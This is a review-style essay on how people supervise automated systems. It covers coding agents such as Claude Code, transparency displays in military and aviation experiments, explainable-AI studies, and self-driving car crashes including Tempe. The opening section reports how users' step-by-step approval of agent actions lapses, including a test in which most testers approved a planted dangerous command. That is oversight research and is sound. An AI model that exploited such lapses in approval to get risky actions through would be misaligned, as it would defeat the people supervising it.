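Programmers who use AI agents have to supervise long chains of actions on real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user chose to let it run freely. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run freely in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

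Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. The figures also don't show that individuals change with experience, because people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

People approved fewer individual steps as tasks grew harder. In software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Complex tasks may also come mainly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. But Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often on complex tasks, and it stopped to ask for clarification more than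 twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude models classified the tasks, and Anthropic could not see whether people reviewed the finished work elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that experts delegated more to the agent than novices did. An expert's instruction led to about twelve actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice's. Users made 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The difference between experts and novices is the opposite of what Lee and Moray's finding might suggest, since experts have more confidence in their own ability. Experts can probably delegate more because they give more precise instructions and notice errors more quickly, so their self-confidence includes confidence that they can catch the agent's mistakes.

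People who approve an agent's actions step by step can also miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

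The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making an automated check, rather than step-by-step approval, the default on most of its subscription plans. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading requests that almost never matter. Requests to approve a plan of work are less frequent and concern what the user wants, which the user knows best.

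### When people take over and when they give way

People seem most likely to defer to a machine when accepting its suggestion is the quickest option. The people in the smoke only had to walk where the robot pointed, and a busy aviator only had to accept a prompt. The puzzle solvers had to spend some of their 30 seconds asking for help, which may be why the time limit did not lead more of them to use the chatbot. Designers can therefore influence how people respond to pressure by choosing whether the machine acts unless someone objects or waits for someone to ask.

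People are more likely to go back to relying on themselves when they have seen the machine fail, have a workable alternative and have a moment to compare the machine with that alternative. The maze players had all three, and about half of them stopped following the bad guide when survival was the goal. An aviator with four tasks has a much poorer alternative, because taking one task back from the machine means neglecting the others.

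Higher stakes make people more careful only if they have the time and knowledge to check. Pay and feedback helped people reject wrong answers to puzzles they could solve themselves. A real emergency raises the stakes but leaves less time to think, and operational pressure in military targeting can do the same.

The evidence is weakest on whether opacity itself makes people rely on their own judgement instead when a task gets hard. None of these studies compared a clear machine with an opaque one under both light and heavy workloads. The maze players stopped relying on the robot because it had guided them badly, which they could see without knowing how it chose its route. The chatbot gave a short explanation with every answer, including the wrong answers, which people followed four times out of five.

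## Do explanations and transparent displays improve reliance?

Explanations and detailed displays can make people trust or like a machine more without helping them tell good advice from bad. To find out whether these features improve reliance, researchers have to measure how often the person and the machine together get the right answer.

Suppose a machine recommends one of two options, and a person either accepts the recommendation or takes the other option. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the machine is right, *a* the share of its right recommendations that the person accepts, and *w* the share of its wrong ones that the person accepts. Then

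accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *w*).

A good explanation leads people to accept more of the machine's correct recommendations (*a*), fewer of its wrong ones (*w*), or both. But an explanation can also raise the accuracy of people's decisions just by making them accept more recommendations, right or wrong. If the machine is right 80% of the time, and its explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, accuracy rises by 3 points. If the machine is right half the time, the same explanations don't change accuracy. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people understand the machine better, unless researchers also report how often people accepted its mistakes.

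### Three levels of transparency

Much of the research on displays uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which has three stages. These are perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model lists what a user needs to know about a machine at each stage.

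The table gives an example screen for each level. The level 1 screen comes from a convoy simulation in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The other two come from an experiment in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), in which people chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission.

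| Level | What the user learns | Example screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's goals, current actions and plans | A map shows the convoy's route as a solid line and a proposed detour as a dashed one, with a message recommending the change. |
| 2 | Its reasoning | A chart labels each vehicle "Better" or "Poorer" on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. Bars compare the machine's scores for the two vehicles. |
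| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | The bars also show which hazards the machine took into account, such as a thunderstorm, and how much each one changes a vehicle's score. |

Each level includes the information from the levels below it. The level 3 screen here shows predictions but not their uncertainty, which a designer could show with a range of arrival times or the chance that the mission will succeed.

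The model describes what a display could contain, but not how much of that information a busy person can use. Wright and colleagues expected more information to help up to a point, beyond which it would overload people and make them less careful.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) found that people performed better and trusted a software agent more as its transparency increased, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles on 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. The agent recommended a best plan and a second choice for every mission. In three missions out of eight, it was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander intended. An agent that is wrong this often gives people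 a strong reason to read the display.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports two more studies in which displays based on the model could help performance without adding to workload. Trust rose with transparency, but only up to a point, and information about uncertainty did not raise it further. This is not a flaw in the display, because people have little reason to trust a machine more when they learn that it is unsure.

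Wright and colleagues looked more closely at which mistakes people made. In their first experiment, 60 people each supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, 12 of them right and 6 wrong. A commander told participants by message whether a reported danger was real or had cleared, so they had all the information they needed to judge each recommendation.

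One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the report. The second experiment used 60 new people and gave them all a more informative map, which showed dangers on the detour as well as on the original route. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer and stated how much weight it gave each danger.

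| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Trust rating (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| First experiment: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| First experiment: reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |
| Second experiment: no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 51.8 |
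| Second experiment: reason and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, people who saw no reasons for the recommendations accepted more than half of the wrong ones, while those who saw reasons accepted about a fifth. Those who saw reasons were not significantly more likely to reject correct recommendations. Of the 17 people who accepted no wrong recommendations, 15 were in the two groups that saw reasons.

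Adding the age of the report undid most of this improvement. RoboLeader did not indicate how to interpret the age, and a four-hour-old report of a bomb may or may not still be true. Wright and colleagues argue that this ambiguity made people complacent and led them to defer to the agent. The number of mistakes fits this explanation, but overall decision times did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is little direct evidence that people thought less.

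In the first experiment, the group that made the fewest mistakes also reported the least trust in RoboLeader, although the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that saw the report's age. A designer who chose the display that people said they trusted most would have picked the one with the report's age, and users would have accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as with the reason alone.

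In the second experiment, RoboLeader's reasons made no significant difference. Comparing the two experiments suggests that the extra information on the map mattered more. When RoboLeader gave no reasons, people who could see dangers on both routes accepted far fewer wrong recommendations than those in the first experiment, but they rejected more than four times as many right ones and made slightly more mistakes overall. Seeing more of the situation apparently made people more willing to overrule the agent, but not much better at judging when to do so.

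Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency helps more with an unreliable machine or a reliable one. Their 193 participants each judged 120 missions with an adviser that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. About half saw the bars without the hazards, and the rest saw the more detailed screen that included the hazards. Participants chose a vehicle and said whether the adviser's information was accurate. When the adviser recommended the right vehicle, an answer counted as correct only if the participant accepted the recommendation and judged the information correctly.

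By that measure, people were correct 94% of the time with the detailed screen and 88% with the simpler one. People did worse with an unreliable adviser when they used the simpler screen, but not when they used the detailed one. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the disuse that an unreliable machine usually causes.

That conclusion is less certain because the measure also counted people as wrong if they accepted the right vehicle but misjudged the information. The detailed screen made faulty information much easier to spot. If the adviser had overlooked a storm on a vehicle's path, the storm appeared on the map but was missing from the bar. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people noticing such errors rather than from their rejecting good advice less often.

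Transparency did not reduce misuse. With the reliable adviser, people rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when using the detailed screen and 67% when using the simpler one. With the unreliable adviser and the detailed screen, they rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the details less carefully when the adviser was usually right, but the researchers did not track where people looked. The reliable adviser recommended the wrong vehicle in at most 12 of the 120 missions, so each person had few chances to catch an error.

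The detailed screen did not affect trust, which depended on how reliable the adviser was. But with the detailed screen, people took an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18 to make correct decisions, and they reported a slightly lower workload. Gegoff and colleagues attribute these benefits to the screen's icons and bars, since many earlier displays had explained the machine's reasoning in text.

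### Twenty-four Army aviators

Pilots might benefit less from a transparent display, because it gives them one more thing to watch while they do several tasks at once. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Army laboratory that had run the experiment with 17 aviators. Twenty-four aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did the same four kinds of task: tracking a target, managing fuel, monitoring lights and answering radio calls.

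This time the software estimated an aviator's workload from the tasks in progress, and acted when the estimate became too high or too low. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest that the aviator automate a task or take one back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. With forced handoffs, the software made the change itself, and the aviator could not prevent or reverse it.

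The opaque display showed only the switches. The transparent one added a panel with the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handoff. The panel also let aviators adjust how the software made its decisions, so the transparent display gave them more control as well as more information. Every aviator spent ten minutes with each combination of display and handoff.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload, while the opaque one gave aviators a better understanding of the situation. They found no significant effect of transparency on trust (*p* = .098, above the usual .05 cutoff). They recommend that Army aircraft use opaque displays and voluntary handoffs by default, and offer more detail on request.

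However, the averages they publish do not support the conclusion about workload. The table combines their figures for voluntary and forced handoffs.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for monitoring the lights (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Workload rating after each session (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
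| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Ability to predict what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

On these figures, aviators with the transparent display multitasked more efficiently, monitored the lights better, felt no busier and did much better on questions about what would happen next. They did worse only on comprehension. Vogl and colleagues, however, say the opaque display was better for both comprehension and the questions about what would happen next.

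The finding of higher workload comes from a score that combines ten measures using principal components analysis. This method assigns plus and minus signs arbitrarily, so researchers have to check the original measures to see which direction means more workload. The team may have misread the score's direction, or the published averages may contain an error. Either way, this experiment is poor evidence that transparency burdens pilots. It also does not show that transparency has no effect on trust, because a modest effect could easily go undetected in a group of 24.

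The evidence on handoffs is more consistent. When the simulation paused unexpectedly, aviators answered questions about what was going on. Their comprehension scores averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, and their radio task scores averaged 69 and 44, respectively. Some of the difference in comprehension is unsurprising, since one question asked which tasks had been automatic, and people are more likely to remember a switch they pressed themselves.

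Vogl and colleagues also report more trust with voluntary handoffs (*p* = .002), based on a combination of questionnaires, use of the automation and eye movements. Only one of these measures differed significantly by itself, which was the share of looking time aviators spent on the fuel task while the software was managing it. This was about 26% with forced handoffs and 13% with voluntary ones. The team interprets the extra looking as distrust, but an aviator who may get the task back at any moment, without being asked, has good reason to watch it even if the software is doing it well.

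### What explanations add to an AI's predictions

A larger group of experiments involves AI systems that sort cases into categories, such as whether a review is positive or a loan is safe. Haag (2026) pooled 33 of these studies in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" means explainable AI). In every study, people chose between options with a known right answer, and Haag compared how often they were correct.

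People given an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given only the predictions by just 0.09. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage points, giving them both predictions and explanations would raise their accuracy by about 5 points, while adding explanations to the predictions would raise it by about 1.

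Even that small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, or how much flaws such as unclear random assignment could have distorted its result. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it could be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the average benefit was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

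The kind of explanation made no significant difference to results. Showing which facts had influenced the prediction improved results by 0.11, showing similar cases improved them by 0.07, and showing what change would have led to a different prediction lowered them by 0.02.

The average combines quite different results, though most of the variation came from a few experimental conditions. Some groups without explanations saw the AI's confidence, which may have made explanations look less useful than they are. Haag measured only accuracy, not whether explanations saved people time or taught them something for later. Even so, a designer who adds a typical explanation to a typical classifier should not expect users to make noticeably better decisions. Atf and Lewis had already found only a weak link between explainability and reported trust.

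### Why explanations can make people accept wrong answers

An explanation usually gives the evidence for the machine's answer. If an AI wrongly classifies a restaurant review as positive, it may highlight "delicious" and "friendly" but not the sarcastic last line. This directs the reader's attention to the words that support the mistake, and a reader who checks them will find nothing wrong because they really are in the review.

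*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from AI systems that were about as accurate as the people using them, so people could not do well just by deferring to the AI. The AI's help improved people's decisions, but explanations did not improve them further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In the formula, the explanations raised both *a* and *w*, and when the AI is only moderately accurate, the increase in one offsets much of the gain from the other.

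Explanations written by language models may have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI more when its predictions were right than when they were wrong, and this difference was clearest when they saw no explanation. Explanations increased reliance, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs replicating, but it is what one would expect from text written to persuade.

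*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single overall verdict, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice into parts. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The researchers warn that these results are not evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. As in the example at the start of this section, people can get more answers right by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right.

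Explanations can sometimes reveal an AI's mistake by contradicting each other. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted. When both were wrong in the same way, they could doubly mislead people. A second explanation is therefore most useful if it can fail independently of the first. If a language model writes a caption to fit its own highlighted image, the caption doesn't provide an independent check.

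### When an explanation makes checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people may ignore explanations because reading them is not worth the effort. They propose that people weigh the drawbacks of engaging with a task against those of simply accepting the AI's answer, and that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it changes that comparison.

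In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. Explanations could reduce overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check.

Mazes show why this can work. Finding a way through a large maze may take minutes, but anyone can see within seconds whether a drawn path crosses a wall. The explanation only has to give the user something that would look wrong if the answer were wrong, and does not have to describe how the AI found the path.

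Most explanations of AI predictions do not provide this. A chart may show that a person's education raised an AI's estimate of their income, but the user still doesn't know what the person earns. To judge whether education should have counted for so much, the user would need about as much knowledge as is built into the AI. This would explain why Haag found such small benefits, and why the kind of explanation made little difference.

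The vehicle experiments fit the same account. In Gegoff's task, people could compare the hazards on the map with those on the bars, so a missing symbol revealed an error almost at once. In Wright's first experiment, people could compare RoboLeader's reason with the commander's messages. If RoboLeader recommended a detour because of a bomb and the commander had just reported the road clear, the recommendation was plainly wrong. The age of the report didn't give people such a clear way to check the recommendation.

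Making a machine's advice easy to check only helps if people check it. Users of Gegoff's reliable adviser had the same clues as users of the unreliable one, but rejected fewer of its mistakes. If a machine is wrong once in ten missions, nine checks out of ten will find nothing, and even a quick check can start to seem like wasted effort. Pay can make checking seem more worthwhile, as it did in the maze experiments. A display can also help by making errors visible without a deliberate search.

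A display that works for one task may fail for another because its usefulness depends heavily on what the user can check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. It recommends that researchers measure how well people recover from the AI's errors, as well as how confident or trusting they feel.

### Making people think first

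Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing. One required people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. Another made them wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed it only if they asked. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

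However, the designs that reduced overreliance the most received the worst ratings. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the versions that best protected people from the AI's mistakes. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs than others did.

The soldier and apartment experiments also suggested that reliance depends on whether people answer before or after they see the machine's advice. Most of the experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer alone first, which is one of Buçinca's forcing designs. People who use an AI at work usually see its answer straight away, so they may accept more of its mistakes than the participants did.

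Forcing people to think also has drawbacks. It takes time, which an aviator with four tasks may not have, and it can lead people to reject right answers. By the formula, that loss grows with the machine's accuracy. If a machine is right 95% of the time, rejecting an extra 1% of its right answers cancels the benefit of catching an extra 19% of its wrong ones. Forcing is therefore easiest to justify when the machine is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer is much more serious than rejecting a right one.

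## What has happened with self-driving cars?

A person in a moving car may have only a few seconds to check what the machine is doing. How much that matters depends on whether the machine assists the driver or drives the car itself. Driver assistance steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but a person has to watch the road and take over when the system can't cope. A self-driving car does all the driving, at least on the roads it was built for, and the people inside are passengers.

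Engineers grade cars on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5. *Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) describes the lower levels by what the driver may stop doing. Level 1 frees the driver's feet, level 2 the hands, and level 3 the eyes, although the driver must still be ready to take over. Levels 4 and 5 don't require anyone to be ready to take over.

The main risk with driver assistance is that drivers trust it too much, because it works well enough to make supervising it boring but still needs supervision. Passengers in a self-driving car have nothing to supervise, so the more likely problem is that people refuse to ride in one. Test cars are meant to drive themselves eventually, but until they can, the employee behind the wheel has the same dull job as a driver using assistance.

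### Telling drivers what the car is doing, and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested whether drivers benefit when a car explains its actions. In a simulator, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a car that braked automatically if debris or a jaywalker appeared. One group heard a voice announce what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard no message.

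Students who heard the reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. The effect on driving was less clear. Of six safety measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, the groups differed only in how often the car ran over the edge of the road. This happened an average of 2.8 times when students heard only what the car was doing, and 1.1 times when they also heard the reason. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing.

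Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. That is possible, but with six independent measures there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will differ by luck. The researchers also report that hearing both messages made students anxious, but their figures are hard to interpret. They say that higher scores mean better feelings, yet the group they describe as feeling worst has a higher score than the group they describe as feeling best.

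The timing of explanations seems to matter too. In DBusiness' *Report trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says that explanations promoted trust only if people heard them before the car acted.

The effect of an explanation on trust depends on how dangerous the situation seems. Tanevska and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a full explanation of the car's behaviour with a simple one and with none. When people thought the risk was low, they trusted the car most with the full explanation and least with none. When they thought the risk was high, the order reversed, perhaps because frightened passengers don't want to hear details about a possible collision.

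Tanevska and colleagues asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine themselves in an automated car while looking at pictures of the view from the driver's seat. On a highway, another vehicle cut in and the car braked hard. In a suburb, the car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees. Half the participants saw a simple display with a map and the car's speed. The others also saw the information the car was processing and the action it recommended.

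The detailed display raised trust slightly. On the highway, a randomly chosen person who saw it had about a 59% chance of giving a higher trust rating than someone who saw the simple one (50% would mean no difference). The detailed display had almost no effect on how much control people said they would leave to the car. The driving scene had a much larger effect. A randomly chosen person in the suburb had more than an 80% chance of feeling more comfortable than someone on the highway.

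The display did affect control in one scene. When the car slowed down in the suburb before anyone could see the school, people with the simple display wanted to take back more control than people with the detailed one. They could not tell whether the car had made a mistake or had information they lacked. This supports the view that opacity reduces reliance mainly when a machine does something surprising. But the participants were looking at pictures at home, so they risked nothing by leaving control to an imaginary car.

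### Showing that the car is unsure

A car can also show how certain its automation is, without giving reasons. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol that told drivers when the automation was uncertain. Participants did other tasks while a highly automated system drove, and had to cooperate with it to stay safe. When the automation failed, those who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the seconds left before a crash if nothing changed). They also understood better when the system could fail, and they trusted it more.

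Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a finer scale, with seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers who could see the bars took over faster when they needed to and spent longer on other tasks. A later simulator experiment, *Automation Transparency*, likewise found that showing uncertainty helped people calibrate their trust and take over more safely. Participants adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed. However, the visual display increased their workload and made it harder to do other tasks.

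The disagreement about other tasks matters because free time is much of what buyers want from automation. A driver who has to keep reading an uncertainty gauge has exchanged one monitoring job for another. An occasional symbol or sound may be a better compromise, since it needs the driver's attention only when it appears.

These experiments are more encouraging than most of those in which people classified things while seeing an AI's confidence. Unlike people guessing a stranger's income, drivers can look at the road when the car is unsure and usually see for themselves what to do. But an uncertainty display can only help if the software detects that something is wrong. A car will show full confidence while driving into an obstacle if its sensors have missed it altogether.

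### Drivers who watched and did not act

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied what drivers do in that situation. The Volvo researchers had 106 company employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly around a test track behind another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the road, leaving participants about three seconds before their own car reached it.

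The first of three experiments tested how well people would watch the road. The 30 participants received only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered to avoid it.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. The researchers added reminders that appeared when a driver looked away for too long, and they told people much more about what the car could not do.

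| What drivers learned beforehand | Reminders | Drivers who hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duty to supervise | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 |
| Half an hour of training, with videos of risky situations | Eyes on the road | 7 of 30 |
| The same training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |

The reminders kept drivers watching the road and, when told to, holding the wheel. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Holding the wheel did not make a crash less likely. The drivers had been told explicitly in training that the car would not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer.

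Most of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. Their average trust in the car's ability to handle the situation was 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. Some may have been rationalising their behaviour, since they gave the ratings afterwards. But the gap is much larger than one would expect from the weak link between trust and reliance that Patton found across studies. Trust may determine whether a person intervenes when they have about three seconds and only need to judge whether the car will stop.

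Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed what people had learned in class up to two weeks earlier. Some drivers kept trusting the car even after they saw it fail. For the 16 drivers with the manual, the car drifted into the next lane fifteen minutes before they reached the garbage bag. Six of them let it drift, and five later hit the bag. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity, because they had good evidence that the car could follow a road and keep its distance, and they extended that trust to obstacles.

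The track probably made people more passive than they would be in traffic. They knew they were in an experiment and that a backup driver was in the car, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The 28% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often drivers would fail on a public road. The experiment shows, however, that a driver who is watching, holding the wheel and well informed can still do nothing. Victor and colleagues conclude that carmakers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge.

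### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is the US federal agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents, and it does not assign legal blame.

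The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. The table shows how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | Looking down |
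| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
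| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Looking up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Hearing the first alert |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Starting to steer |

Two design choices largely explain why Uber's software failed to predict the woman's path. Engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but each reclassification erased the record of movement that would have helped the software predict where she was going.

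The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a third choice by Uber delayed the braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so its engineers had programmed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave no warning during that second. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe. The alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from the woman, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

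Everything therefore depended on the operator, who was watching a television show on her phone. A camera inside the car showed that for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On her previous trip along the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

The software's opacity played only a small part in the operator's failure to act. Her tablet showed the route and the car's movement along it, but not that the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. An attentive operator would not have needed that information. The NTSB found that the streetlights lit the road well enough for a driver to see the pedestrian, and that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking in time to prevent the crash.

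An alarm when the software first detected the woman might have given the operator enough time to stop the car. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car had alerted the operator that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had reacted as quickly to an alarm at first detection, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, and the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. But at that point the software had classified the woman as a vehicle that was not in the way, and an alarm for every such object would sound almost constantly. The software's changing classifications of her were a better sign of trouble, but they began to alternate only 3.8 seconds before impact, so a three-second response would have left too little time to stop.

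Volvo's emergency system would probably have done better than any warning to the operator. The SUV came with automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had turned it off during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, even with no response from the driver. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in an independent test with a crash dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

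### What the safety board said about complacency

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. It cited research from factories, air traffic control and aviation showing that people become worse at detecting failures as a machine becomes more reliable.

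Nobody measured how much the Uber operator trusted the car, so her complacency is an inference from her behaviour. Watching television at work could also be explained as misconduct, since she had been trained for three weeks and company policy banned phones. But the job also encouraged complacency. She had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

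The NTSB put much of the responsibility on Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It recorded its operators on camera but rarely looked at the recordings, so it missed their phone use. The board also found that the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed to the crash. Uber's choices are a clear example of what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, in which designers automate a task and leave a person with whatever remains.

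When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, programmed the software to remember an object's earlier positions, and began phasing out the one-second delay. Most of these changes made the car less dependent on a perfectly attentive human. Uber also gave its operators more training, including on what the software could and could not do.

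### Driver assistance on ordinary roads

Unlike the operator in Tempe, owners of cars with driver assistance are not paid to watch, and many have had no training. The NTSB had already investigated two crashes of Teslas with level 2 automation, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018, and found that inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause of both. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert them if they were not. Most replied with plans to do so.

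*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* adds that investigators of such crashes have noted that the misuse was foreseeable. It also identifies two common sources of error, mistaken ideas about what the system can do and confusion about whether it is on. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla* (2023), researchers recorded conversations among people trying out a Tesla Model X. When an experimenter asked one driver to turn Autopilot back on, the driver was surprised to learn that it was off. This opacity was more basic than not knowing how the car made decisions, because the driver was mistaken about who was steering.

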